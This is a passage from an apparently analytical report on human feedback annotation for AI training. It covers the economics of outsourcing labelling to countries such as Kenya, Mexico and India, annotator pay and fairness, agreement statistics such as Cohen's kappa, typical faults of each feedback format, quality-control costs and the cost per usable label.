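For annotation, comparing the prices buyers pay makes more sense than comparing the wages workers receive. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI paid the vendor Sama $12.50 an hour for text labelling in Kenya, of which most workers took home no more than $1.44. The median US data worker in the union survey earned $15, which would cost a buyer about $22.50 with Mercor's average markup. At these prices, moving the work to Kenya would save money only if it took less than 1.8 times as many hours, whereas the limit would be about ten times if buyers paid only the wages. The figures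 come from different years and vendors, but the buyer clearly saves much less than the wage gap suggests.

A task has a low t(i) if the developer can write down the instructions and check the output cheaply, and if the work doesn't require local language, culture or licences. Written instructions can soon prove incomplete. One Sama worker asked OpenAI how to classify a story in which a character's consent became ambiguous, and the documents Perrigo reviewed contain no reply. Checking can also be expensive. If a US reviewer spends 15 minutes checking each hour of foreign work, the review costs about $5.60, more than half of the $10 the buyer saved by moving that hour abroad.

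| Format | Easier to move when | Harder to move when |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | A short written rule settles most cases | The verdict depends on what local readers find offensive |
| Pairwise comparison | One answer is wrong or fails a test | Both are right and differ in tone |
| Ranking | The same test applies to every answer | Annotators have to weigh subtle differences in a second language |
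| Critique | Annotators can tick reasons from a list | They have to write fluent comments |
| Edit | Someone has already written down what to change | The editor has to find the faults |
| Demonstration | A computer can test the result, as with code | The answer has to sound native |
| Rubric | The subject is the same everywhere, as in chemistry | The criteria depend on national law or professional rules |

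A format can be easy to send to lower-wage countries for one subject and hard for another. An engineer in Cairo can demonstrate how to fix a program, and the buyer can run the program to check the fix. But even giving a thumbs up to a letter to a US tax office may require someone who knows US tax law.

Moving tasks abroad doesn't necessarily hurt workers at home. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model, it lowers the firm's costs, so the firm may expand and need more of the work that stays. But workers who lose their tasks compete for the remaining ones, and the product may become cheaper, both of which can hurt workers at home. American generalists would benefit only if developers still needed them for part of the work.

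### NVIDIA's annotators by country

NVIDIA's two HelpSteer3 papers are unusually useful because they list annotators' countries by subject and format. They report each country's share of annotators, not of labels, so someone who judged five pairs presumably counts as much as someone who judged 500.

| Subject and format | US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | India | Egypt | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
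| General: comparisons and critiques | 89% | 2.8% | Under 0.05% | 2.8% |
| General: edits | 54% | 0.2% | None | 43.9% |
| STEM: comparisons and critiques | 90% | 2.5% | None | 3.1% |
| STEM: edits | 69% | None | None | 28.2% |
| Code: comparisons and critiques | 36% | 19.9% | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| Code: edits | 35% | 27.9% | 18.1% | 0.5% |

Where comparison work goes depends heavily on its subject. India supplied 2.8% of the people who compared general answers but 19.9% of those who compared code, while the five richer English-speaking countries supplied 89% and 36%, respectively. Scale AI recruited both groups for the same project, so neither the format nor the vendor explains the difference. Code is easier to check, and annotators' English may matter less for judging it. Scale AI also required work experience in software, which may have led it to recruit in countries with many engineers.

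It is harder to explain why STEM work stayed in rich countries, since India and Egypt also have many science graduates. Wang and colleagues write in the critique paper that Scale AI separated the STEM questions from a larger set and sent them to suitable specialists. The company may have found many of those specialists among its general annotators, which would explain why the two groups come from almost the same mix of countries.

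The country figures for comparisons and critiques are the same because the same people did both. The figures therefore don't show where a buyer would send either format on its own.

Edits are a better test because NVIDIA assigned them to separate groups of workers. Mexico supplied 2.8% of the people who critiqued general answers but 43.9% of those who edited them. In STEM, it supplied 3.1% of critics and 28.2% of editors. In code, however, the five English-speaking countries supplied about the same share of editors as of critics.

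Location therefore varied with format for two subjects but hardly for the third. The direction is surprising because editing an English answer requires good written English. One explanation is that the critiques gave editors written instructions, which makes work easier to move. Another is that Scale AI happened to be recruiting heavily in Mexico when it needed editors. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because NVIDIA left the best and worst answers out of the editing stage.

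Some of NVIDIA's editors ignored the critiques. This isn't evidence against Mexican annotators, because the paper doesn't break the bad edits down by country and suggests that editors had a reason to avoid problems that would take a lot of work to fix.

Language restricts where buyers can send work, but it doesn't always keep the work in rich countries. Among annotators of non-English answers, 12.9% were in China and 7.1% in South Korea, as expected from the languages involved. But 2.1% were in Benin, where French is the official language, compared with 5.0% in France.

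Annotators doing the same task may also have earned different amounts. Wang and colleagues report that Scale AI bases pay on the project, the required skills and regional living costs, among other factors. An engineer in Egypt could therefore earn less than one in the United States for judging the same two programs.

### What has gone abroad, and at what pay

Sama's work for OpenAI is the best-documented case. In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 for labeling text that described sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. It used the labels to train a filter for ChatGPT. Workers classified passages and didn't write answers, so the format was close to binary feedback. About three dozen people did the work, and Sama delivered the last batch in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

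Three of the workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. But Sama says they had to label 70, or about one every eight minutes. At $12.50 an hour, OpenAI would have paid between $0.45 and $0.75 a passage if the workers are right, and $1.61 if Sama is.

Based on payslips and interviews, Perrigo put Sama workers' take-home pay at $1.32 to $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of what OpenAI paid Sama. Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74, but wouldn't say which jobs earned the most. Either way, the workers received a much smaller share than Mercor's contractors, who get about two-thirds of its revenue. This is partly because Sama's price also covered offices, benefits, managers and quality checks, while Mercor's contractors work from home and pay their own taxes.

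Later sources give monthly pay, and their definitions differ slightly:

| Work | Pay | Local comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Text labelling at Sama in Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32–$2 an hour after tax | Minimum for a Nairobi receptionist: $1.52 an hour |
| Data work at Sama in Kenya, from August 2025 | At least $238 a month | Above the minimum wage |
| Data work and moderation at Appen in the Philippines, 2024–25 | $278 a month | Basic pay 15% above the regional minimum |
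| Data work for various companies in Kenya, 2026 | About $170 a month for women and $200 for men | Most earned at least the minimum for similar jobs |

The 2025 figure for Sama comes from Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores employers on working conditions. It is equivalent to about $1.20 an hour if workers have 22 nine-hour shifts a month, as was typical at Sama a few years earlier. The median in the US survey was more than 12 times as high.

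Fairwork (2025) also assessed the Appen site, where about 1,400 data workers label ordinary product photos or moderate explicit material. Of the 129 workers Fairwork surveyed, 57% said they worried about covering their living costs always or most of the time. Conditions elsewhere in the country may be worse. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites a 2025 report in which Filipinos who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI said they earned less than the legal minimum wage and had no health insurance or paid leave.

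The 2026 figures come from *Life After Meta* (2026), a survey of 57 people that the WageIndicator foundation ran with Kenya's Data Labelers Association. The pay figures cover only each person's main platform or employer. Women also did an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. The sample is small, and many answers came while more than 1,000 people were losing their jobs because Meta had ended its contract with Sama.

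In Venezuela, an economic crisis created a large supply of educated people who badly needed dollars. Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two labelling platforms by mid-2018. Much of the demand at the time was for labelled images to train self-driving cars. The nonprofit vendor Karya paid much better in India. TIME reported in 2023 that it paid people about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the minimum wage, to record themselves reading aloud in Indian languages, which is work a developer can't move to a country where nobody speaks those languages.

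Work in lower-wage countries now extends well beyond such basic labelling and recording. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyans whose jobs include working behind sex chatbots. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025) gives the example of people annotating thousands of crime scene images so a model can learn to write autopsy reports. Much of the labour behind a report that may look like expert work can still be image labelling.

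Subcontracting makes it harder to trace the money. Global Fairness Initiative's *Informality Accountability and Labor Rights for Data Workers in East Africa* (2026) argues that companies use layers of subcontractors to get cheap labor while avoiding responsibility for abuses. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), by Mathenge, Okinyi and colleagues, several of whom belong to a union of African content moderators, also describes precarious work that product users never see. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that Fairwork surveyed more than 700 online platform workers and found that none of the 15 platforms it assessed exceeded bare minimum standards.

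These studies mostly describe workers by country, employer or task, and rarely by feedback format. They are good evidence that cheap labelling moved abroad, but they don't show whether workers in Nairobi earn less for comparisons than for critiques.

### Is the pay fair?

Sama and its critics use different benchmarks to judge the pay of its Kenyan data labelers. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) reports Sama's defence that it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double the Kenyan minimum wage and well above a living wage. Sama added that a comparable US wage would be $30 to $45 an hour.

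That last comparison is hard to justify. With 22 nine-hour shifts a month, Sama's pay range is about $1.06 to $1.63 an hour. Even if prices in Nairobi were a quarter of US prices, those wages would buy only what about $4 to $6.50 buys in the United States. Comparing minimum wages doesn't help much either, because double the US federal minimum is $14.50 an hour.

The evidence that the jobs are better than the local alternatives is much stronger. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) reports an experiment that randomly divided 1,115 young applicants, most of them unemployed, into three groups. The first received training in digital work and a referral for a job at Sama, the second received only the training, and the third received neither. After about two and a half years, the first group earned 37% more than the third, and its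 unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Women gained most, earning 60% more than women in the third group.

Only about half of the first group ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably larger than 37%. Training alone didn't significantly raise earnings. The researchers worked with Sama on the study, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the gain came from Sama hiring people who would have done well anyway.

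The trial doesn't show whether the OpenAI project paid fairly. Its participants mostly tagged images and classified data, and their jobs lasted 25 months on average, while the OpenAI work ended within about five months. When Sama cancelled that work, most of the workers moved to other projects and lost their monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and others lost their jobs. Some objected to the cancellation because they needed the money for their families, so the job may have been their best option even if it was harmful.

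Critics usually ask whether workers can live on the pay. Two disputes over this question are about how many people one wage should support. Sama says it follows the Anker method, a standard way to estimate a living wage, but Fairwork found that Sama left out dependants when calculating food costs. In the Philippines, Appen argued that a published living wage was meant for a whole family, which may have several earners, but the foundation that publishes the figure told Fairwork to apply it to each worker.

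Fairwork's evidence has limits too. Sama didn't allow a site visit or a company-wide survey, so Fairwork interviewed 32 workers it found through unions, other contacts and social media. Fairwork gave Sama 3 out of 10 in 2025, down from 5 in 2023. It withholds a point when it lacks evidence, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke a standard.

WageIndicator found that 94% of women and 72% of men doing platform work earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. After it deducted the costs that workers pay themselves, such as insurance, electricity and internet access, only about two in ten men and no women earned enough. Annotators could therefore earn more than the minimum, as Sama says, and still be unable to live on it, as the workers say.

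People also disagree about whether the experience leads to better jobs. Atkin and colleagues found that people who had left Sama still earned more than the control group, though leavers weren't a random sample. In 2026, Edwin Mwaura, who had worked in data labelling for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary companies didn't value his skills. Both could be true, since jobs are harder to find when many people with the same experience are looking.

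The strongest argument for higher pay is that it would cost the buyer relatively little. Doubling a labeller's pay from $1.44 to $2.88 an hour would have added about 12% to OpenAI's hourly price of $12.50, before any extra tax. Buyers might respond by moving work to a country with lower wages, but the lower wages alone would save them little.

### What location does to the data

An annotator's location can affect the data through language and social norms, in ways that depend on the format. A binary label can reflect an annotator's view of what is offensive but not their vocabulary. In a comparison, the annotator can favor one style over another, although the model writes both answers. In edits and demonstrations, annotators add their own words to the training data.

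Clear guidelines reduce the influence of local taste on annotators' judgments. Wang and colleagues told annotators to judge overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Annotators were normally supposed to consider length and simplicity of language only when the answers tied on everything else. With such guidelines, annotators in the Philippines and Britain should agree that an answer with the right date is better than one with the wrong date, but they may still disagree about which answer sounds more polite.

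Moving comparisons to one country to save money may change which answers the model learns to give, because people don't all want the same answers. For the PRISM dataset (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries and found that the choice of people affected which models ranked highest. Recruiting in several countries can reduce this risk, but it costs more.

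The best-known claim about annotators' language is that African annotators may have caused ChatGPT to use the word "delve" far more often than most people do. The journalist Alex Hern suggested this in *The Guardian* in 2024, because the word is common in Nigerian business English. The annotators could have preferred answers that sounded like the formal English they knew.

Human feedback probably contributes to such habits. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward (2025) imitated the feedback process and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain overused words. This doesn't show that the preference is specific to Africans, since people anywhere may take a slightly grand word as a sign of a careful answer.

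The evidence about who did the work doesn't support the claim either. Sama's Kenyan workers labelled harmful text for a filter, so they had no opportunity to teach ChatGPT to write "delve". None of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who reported their nationality were Nigerian. In HelpSteer3, Nigeria supplied 0.6% of the annotators for non-English answers and none for the English ones. OpenAI hasn't published similar figures for the people who trained later versions of ChatGPT, so the claim is unproven but could still be true.

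Feedback may even have moved models away from African English. Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang (2024) found that post-training improved models' understanding of US English more than of Indian or Nigerian English. This finding is about understanding dialects rather than borrowing words from them, but it is a reason to doubt that models trained by low-paid foreign workers write in those workers' dialects.

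### Is specialist work moving too?

Some specialist work has already moved. Nearly two-thirds of HelpSteer3's code annotators, all experienced in software engineering, worked outside the five richer English-speaking countries. But nine in ten of its STEM annotators worked in those five countries, so not every technical subject may follow. Rubric writing can also be international, as it was for HealthBench.

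Buyers have a strong incentive to move specialist work abroad. An engineer at the US job board's median coding rate of $60 an hour would cost about $90 with Mercor's average markup. If an equally good engineer abroad cost $45, the buyer would save $45 an hour, compared with $10 in the earlier text-labelling example. That saving can make the move worthwhile even if the work needs more supervision.

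Workers have an even stronger incentive. At $24 an hour, the lowest platform median for US law, medicine and finance jobs on the AITraining.jobs rate card, ten hours would pay slightly more than a month at Sama's 2025 minimum pay in Kenya. But many of these jobs require knowledge of US rules or residence in particular countries, and vendors that adjust pay for living costs may offer less to workers in cheaper countries.

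Vendors can find skilled workers in lower-wage countries, but so far they often hire them for low-paid annotation that makes little use of their education. Most of WageIndicator's Kenyan respondents had a bachelor's degree. Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) describes highly educated young people in Yaoundé working for international platforms for very little money, including a student who spends his evenings annotating in a cramped internet café.

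## How good are the labels each format produces?

A batch of labels can be judged on agreement (whether different annotators give the same label), accuracy (whether the labels are right), and usefulness (whether training on them improves the model). Buyers most often report agreement, because they can calculate it from the labels alone.

Labels can be good in one sense and bad in another, because agreement between annotators, accuracy, and how much the model learns are different things. In the train and bus example, three hurried annotators might all prefer the friendly answer with the wrong arrival time, so they would agree perfectly but all be wrong. Three careful annotators would all pick the correct answer, but their labels would teach the model very little if it already gets such sums right.

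In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, annotators agreed slightly more often about code than about any other subject. But when Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the code comparisons alone, it chose correctly on only 55% of the coding questions in JudgeBench, a test for AI judges. A model trained on the science comparisons alone scored 67% on the same questions. JudgeBench has just 42 coding questions, so the gap amounts to only five questions, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. They had asked annotators to consider comments and coding style, whereas JudgeBench counts only whether the code works, so labels that followed the instructions still didn't suit this test.

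### Kappa and shared mistakes

Raw agreement makes annotators look better than they are when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two people each judge 100 answers, and each approves 90. They both approve 83 of the answers and both reject 3, so they agree on 86. But if each of them had approved 90% at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

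κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, which is poor. Suppose instead that the two people agree on 86 of 100 comparisons, and each picks the first answer half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 0.72. Binary feedback can therefore have a much lower kappa than comparisons with the same raw agreement, because most answers pass.

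A third annotator who approved all 100 answers without reading them would agree with each of the two careful annotators 90% of the time, more often than those two agree with each other. The third annotator's kappa with either of them would be zero, which would reveal the problem.

Kappa also depends on the number of labels available. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled the same fifty items on a five-level scale. Their kappa was 0.45 or 0.54 on the full scale (the paper gives both figures) and 0.68 after the researchers merged the five levels into two. Merging the levels hid some disagreements without making anyone more accurate. For scales with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement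 of one point.

No version of kappa detects mistakes that annotators share. If two people are each right about 80% of comparisons and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 68%, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If the same confident writing misleads them both, they can agree much more often without being any more accurate. This is a particular risk with long factual answers, because, as *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out, someone comparing them may easily miss one false statement and judge by writing style instead.

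### Typical faults

| Format | Typical fault | What encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | Approving nearly everything, or a standard that drifts | Most answers pass, and the annotator has no second answer for reference |
| Pairwise comparison | Favouring the longer answer, or the one in a certain position | Length and position are obvious at once, while checking takes time |
| Ranking | Guessing the middle places | The closest calls take the most effort |
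| Critique | Mentioning one fault and missing others | One sensible comment looks like finished work |
| Edit | Deleting a passage that needs fixing | Deleting is quicker than writing |
| Demonstration | Pasting in a chatbot's answer | Writing takes a long time |
| Rubric | Choosing criteria that are easy to score over ones that matter | Reviewers are less likely to dispute them |

Drift is a problem for binary feedback because the annotator has to remember how good an answer must be to pass. If she becomes stricter after lunch, the same answer could pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon, and the model would learn from both labels. When she compares two answers, she judges both more strictly, which may not change which one she prefers.

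Comparisons have their own biases, but the effect of an answer's position seems small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA's previous dataset of comparisons (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The gap was especially large for slight preferences, as we'd expect if position mattered most in close calls. But the second answers may also have come more often from stronger models. Showing the answers in random order takes no extra labor and stops the bias from consistently favouring one model.

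Length may be a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues tested a reward model trained on HelpSteer3's English comparisons. It ranked good short answers above bad short ones 85% of the time, but above bad long ones only 60% of the time. For a reward model trained on the non-English comparisons, the drop was much smaller, from 85% to 78%, although the annotators who made those comparisons agreed with each other slightly less. This is indirect evidence about annotators, and the two sets of comparisons also differed in language, vendor and questions.

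Careless ranking does more damage when the list is long. Someone who finds the best and worst of four answers and guesses the order of the other two still gets at least five of the six implied pairs right. Someone who does the same with nine answers guesses the order of seven, so 21 of the 36 pairs are guesses. The developer can't tell the guessed pairs from the other 15, so it is unclear how often annotators guess.

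NVIDIA collected several critiques of each answer, partly because a single critique can leave out problems. Wang and colleagues note that people who agree about how helpful an answer is may still notice different problems. Many critiques also describe an answer without saying how to improve it. The researchers trained a model to imitate the human critiques and estimated that, of ten critiques it wrote of an answer, only about two were useful to an editor.

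NVIDIA's early edits were worse than its later ones, and the bad ones tended to shorten answers because deleting is easier than writing. But the change in length varied too widely among both bad and good edits to identify the bad ones by length alone. When editors and critics disagreed, the researchers usually found that the critics were right. They had the bad edits redone and used 3,274 pairs of bad and good edits to train a model to tell them apart. If all the redone answers went into the final set of 6,044 general and science edits, more than half of that set had needed a second attempt.

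### Do scores and comparisons give the same verdict?

If two formats measure the same thing, they should usually favour the same answer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on short answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The researchers paid 26 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $18 an hour. Thirteen scored single answers from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen compared answers in pairs and could call a tie. Four workers labelled each item, and the researchers combined three of the four labels. They checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the comparison.

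The two formats gave different results on 59% of the 500 pairs. They picked opposite winners on only 14% of the pairs. On the other 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Scoring produced more ties, 41% against 31%, because two answers can both deserve a 6 even if one is slightly better.

People also disagree when they use the same format. In the comparison group, Bansal and colleagues checked the fourth annotator's verdict against the combined verdict of the other three, giving half a point when only one of the two was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, almost the same as the 63.1% between scores and comparisons under the same rule. The baseline is imperfect because combining three labels removes some noise, so two groups of three using one format should have agreed more often. Still, much of the 59% disagreement between formats probably reflects ordinary differences between people.

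The researchers also had GPT-3.5 do both tasks, which rules out differences between people as an explanation. Its verdicts differed between the tasks on 58% of about 42,000 pairs, although only 9% were reversals. The format therefore seems to matter, mainly for close calls.

Ties also explain much of the disagreement in a newer study, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), in which six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers left out one person who often disagreed with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements among the other five, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68. A developer can avoid ties by forcing a choice, as NVIDIA did, but some of the resulting preferences will be close to guesses.

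Bansal and colleagues also found that a model can do better when it is tested in the same format used to train it. They trained reward models on GPT-3.5's labels, then used them to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the chosen answers with another model's, training on comparisons had raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on scores had raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were about 4 points from comparisons and 5 from scores. A developer that uses one format for both training and testing may therefore overestimate its progress.

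Wang and colleagues ran a better-matched test for HelpSteer2-Preference, in which the same annotators scored both answers and then compared them. The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, partly because someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. But the comparisons did add information, since annotators still showed a consistent preference 45% of the time when two answers had the same score.

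The two kinds of label were also about equally useful for training. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, a model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, and the best model trained only on comparisons reached 92.7%. Using both raised the result to as much as 94.1%. These differences are small, and NVIDIA later stopped using RewardBench because it had become too easy and contained accidental clues to the right answers. But someone who has already read both answers needs little extra time to give two scores and a preference, so it makes sense to collect both kinds of label.

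### NVIDIA's kappa of 0.89

Wang and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa of 0.89, normally a sign of excellent agreement, for the comparisons in HelpSteer3 after removing the most divergent verdicts. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three verdicts that were closest together. They then dropped any pair on which those three were still more than two points apart.

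Cleaning like this raises agreement even if the labels are worthless. If five people each flip a coin, at least three will always get the same result, so keeping the three closest results would produce perfect agreement.

The effect was large in HelpSteer2-Preference, where kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw verdicts to 0.843 after similar cleaning. It reached 0.878 when the researchers also removed pairs with no overall winner. The first step removed 10% of the pairs and the second removed 22% of the rest, about 30% in total.

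There are good reasons to clean the data. Wang and colleagues interpret a wide split among annotators as a sign that the question was too subjective or that some of them had missed something important. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 scored about 5 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on earlier datasets. But HelpSteer3 is more than four times as large as its predecessor and has harder questions, so we can't tell whether the cleaning caused the improvement.

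A reward model may need human guidance most on the items people disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An AI judge giving binary labels scored 0.93 on those items but 0.76 on items where only a plurality agreed. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), an AI judge's scores similarly had a correlation of 0.31 with average human ratings overall, but only 0.10 in one group of highly disputed answers. Part of that drop may occur because disputed answers tend to have similar average ratings, which leaves little variation to predict.

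High agreement also doesn't mean that annotators in different parts of a dataset use the scale in the same way. The firmer verdicts of Scale AI's annotators in HelpSteer3, compared with Translated's, could come from the vendors' training or from easier non-English questions. Translated's questions came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT before April 2023. Adding the previous dataset to the comparison makes both explanations look incomplete:

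| Comparisons | Vendor | Source of questions | Most common verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Firm |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Firm |
| HelpSteer3, non-English | Translated | ShareGPT | Close to a tie |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Close to a tie |

Scale AI's annotators also gave mostly near-ties in the earlier project, so the vendor alone can't explain the difference. The source of the questions can't explain it either, since the code questions also came from ShareGPT and produced firm verdicts. Faults in code may be more clear-cut, or Scale AI may have changed how it trained annotators between the two projects. A developer that merges data from several vendors could avoid the problem by giving each vendor some of the same pairs.

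### Annotators who use chatbots

Most measurements of annotators' use of language models come from academic studies that recruit people online, because vendors rarely publish figures. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific said they had used language models for open-ended questions. Use may have changed despite the similar figures, because the second counts only people who admitted it.

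The researchers' own survey, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, asked people who commission such work. Of the 100 respondents who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed answers written with AI at least once. This figure doesn't measure how many workers use AI, and some respondents probably missed it. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed such answers, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for.

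Researchers mostly guess whether annotators used a chatbot. Of the 44 researchers, 64% mentioned an AI-like style and 64% mentioned suspiciously fast work. An annotator can avoid both signs by asking the chatbot for a plainer style and waiting before submitting. Only five of the 44 used detection software, which Velutharambath and colleagues consider unreliable. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in part of it.

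Annotators have the most to gain from a chatbot when they have to write, so AI use is probably the greatest risk in demonstrations, critiques and rubrics. They have little reason to paste two answers into a chatbot if they can choose between them in six seconds, but doing so could save most of an hour when they have to compare two professional reports. AI use may be hardest to detect in these long comparisons, because the annotator only clicks on a choice and reviewers have no writing to examine. No one seems to have measured this, since the surveys above concern written answers.

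When an annotator pastes in a demonstration written by an AI model, the developer pays for human writing but trains its own model on AI text. Many of the researchers surveyed worried that such text is less varied. When an annotator uses an AI model to make a comparison, the developer pays human rates for AI feedback.

AI labels aren't necessarily less accurate than human ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 165 crowd workers in the United States, working with copying and pasting disabled, agreed with the study's other human annotators less often than language models did. A vendor that rewards agreement might therefore favour people who secretly use a chatbot. The larger problem is that their labels are no longer independent. If three annotators ask the same chatbot, the developer pays for three labels that repeat the same mistakes.

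NVIDIA let its annotators use search engines but not language models, and both of its vendors took steps to enforce the ban. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, the most common precautions were warnings and attention checks. About a third of the researchers who took precautions disabled copying and pasting, which can reduce AI use, but an annotator can still retype an answer from another screen.

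### Quality control and its cost in labor

The main remedies differ greatly in how much work they add. The table assumes a comparison that takes 10 minutes and annotators who are right 80% of the time:

| Remedy | Extra labor per comparison |
|---|---|
| Three annotators for every pair | 20 minutes |
| Two annotators, plus a third if they disagree | About 13 minutes |
| A two-hour trial for each annotator, spread over 25 comparisons | About 5 minutes |
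| Written or marked reasons | From about half a minute to 5 minutes |
| A second person rechecking one label in ten | 1 minute |
| One task in twenty with a planted error | About half a minute |

If annotators make independent mistakes, a majority vote of three raises accuracy from 80% to about 90%, and a vote of five to 94%. Asking a third person only after a disagreement gives the same result as always asking three, because two matching votes decide the majority. Extra votes don't help when all the annotators make the same mistake. For critiques, combining the comments makes more sense than voting, since each person may have found a different fault.

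Trial tasks screen out people who lack the skill or don't follow instructions. NVIDIA required a training course and preliminary assignments for a dataset that preceded HelpSteer3. How much labor a trial adds per comparison depends on how many comparisons each person goes on to make. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3's 40,476 comparisons, and each made an average of only about 20 to 30 judgments on them. If a comparison takes 10 minutes, a two-hour trial adds about 50% to the labor of someone who makes that many, but about 1% for someone who makes 1,000. People may also be less careful once they have passed the trial.

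Written reasons make annotators commit to an explanation that a reviewer can check, though annotators can easily have a chatbot write them. Giving reasons adds little work if annotators note them while reading, and much more if they explain everything afterwards. NVIDIA asked for 10 to 50 words on each preference, but the reasons were disappointing as training data. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report that their best model trained to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a similar model trained to give only the choice scored 90.0%. Writing reasons may still have made the annotators more careful, which the experiment didn't test.

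Review works best when the reviewer knows the subject and has time to repeat the annotator's check. A reviewer who only looks at whether the comments are tidy will miss an invented court case. Rechecking every label nearly doubles the labor. Rechecking a random tenth of the labels takes much less work and may be enough to identify careless annotators, but it leaves most individual mistakes in the data.

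Planting errors is a cheap way to measure annotators' accuracy directly. The developer takes a good answer, changes a date or a figure, and counts how many annotators choose the original over the altered version. This can expose a mistake that all the annotators make, which agreement statistics can't. But it only measures how well annotators catch the kinds of error the developer thought to plant.

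## Which format gives a lab the most for its money?

Developers usually get the most value from demonstrations for the first few hundred examples of a task, and from comparisons after that. This assumes that people provide the feedback, but a model can now label an item for about a tenth of a cent, and users of popular products give feedback for free. Paid annotators are therefore most valuable for finding and correcting the cases that these cheap sources get wrong.

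### What a usable label costs

The cost of a label depends on five numbers:

cost per usable label = (wage × hours × annotators × markup) / share accepted

The wage is an annotator's hourly pay, and the hours are the time one annotator spends on one item. The markup is the vendor's price divided by the annotator's pay, which averages about 1.5 for Mercor. The share accepted is the fraction of finished items the developer keeps.

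The table uses a wage of $30 an hour and the average times from WebGPT, which were 15 minutes for a demonstration and 10 for a comparison:

| | Demonstration | Comparison, one judge | Comparison, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only | $7.50 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| With a markup of 1.5 | $11.25 | $7.50 | $22.50 |
| With 80% accepted as well | $14.06 | $9.38 | $28.13 |

A comparison costs a third less than a demonstration if one person judges it, but twice as much if three do. Three reviews would also use up most of the saving on longer work, since a review in GDPval took about a quarter as long as producing the work.

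Rejected work can also change which option is cheapest. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and local students cost $68.75. But the researchers had to pay all the crowd workers and used only some workers' answers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, more than the students cost. The crowd workers were still cheaper per correct answer, at $59.82 per 100 against $85.13 for the students, but the crowd workers' figure seems to include correct answers from workers whose data the researchers threw out.

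Markups vary too, but wages vary far more. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid £234 to annotators on Prolific and £77.92 to the site, so the total was 1.33 times the annotators' pay. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that labelling by expert oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour. At that rate, a 10-minute comparison would cost $83 with one judge and $250 with three. A developer therefore saves much more by avoiding the need for an oncologist than by switching the oncologist from demonstrations to comparisons.

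### How much information a label carries

A cheap label is a bad purchase if it gives the developer very little information, which can be measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand, so a choice between two responses provides at most 1 bit. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking of them provides at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

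Mistakes reduce these amounts quickly. If a judge is right with probability p and makes mistakes at random, one comparison carries

bits = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

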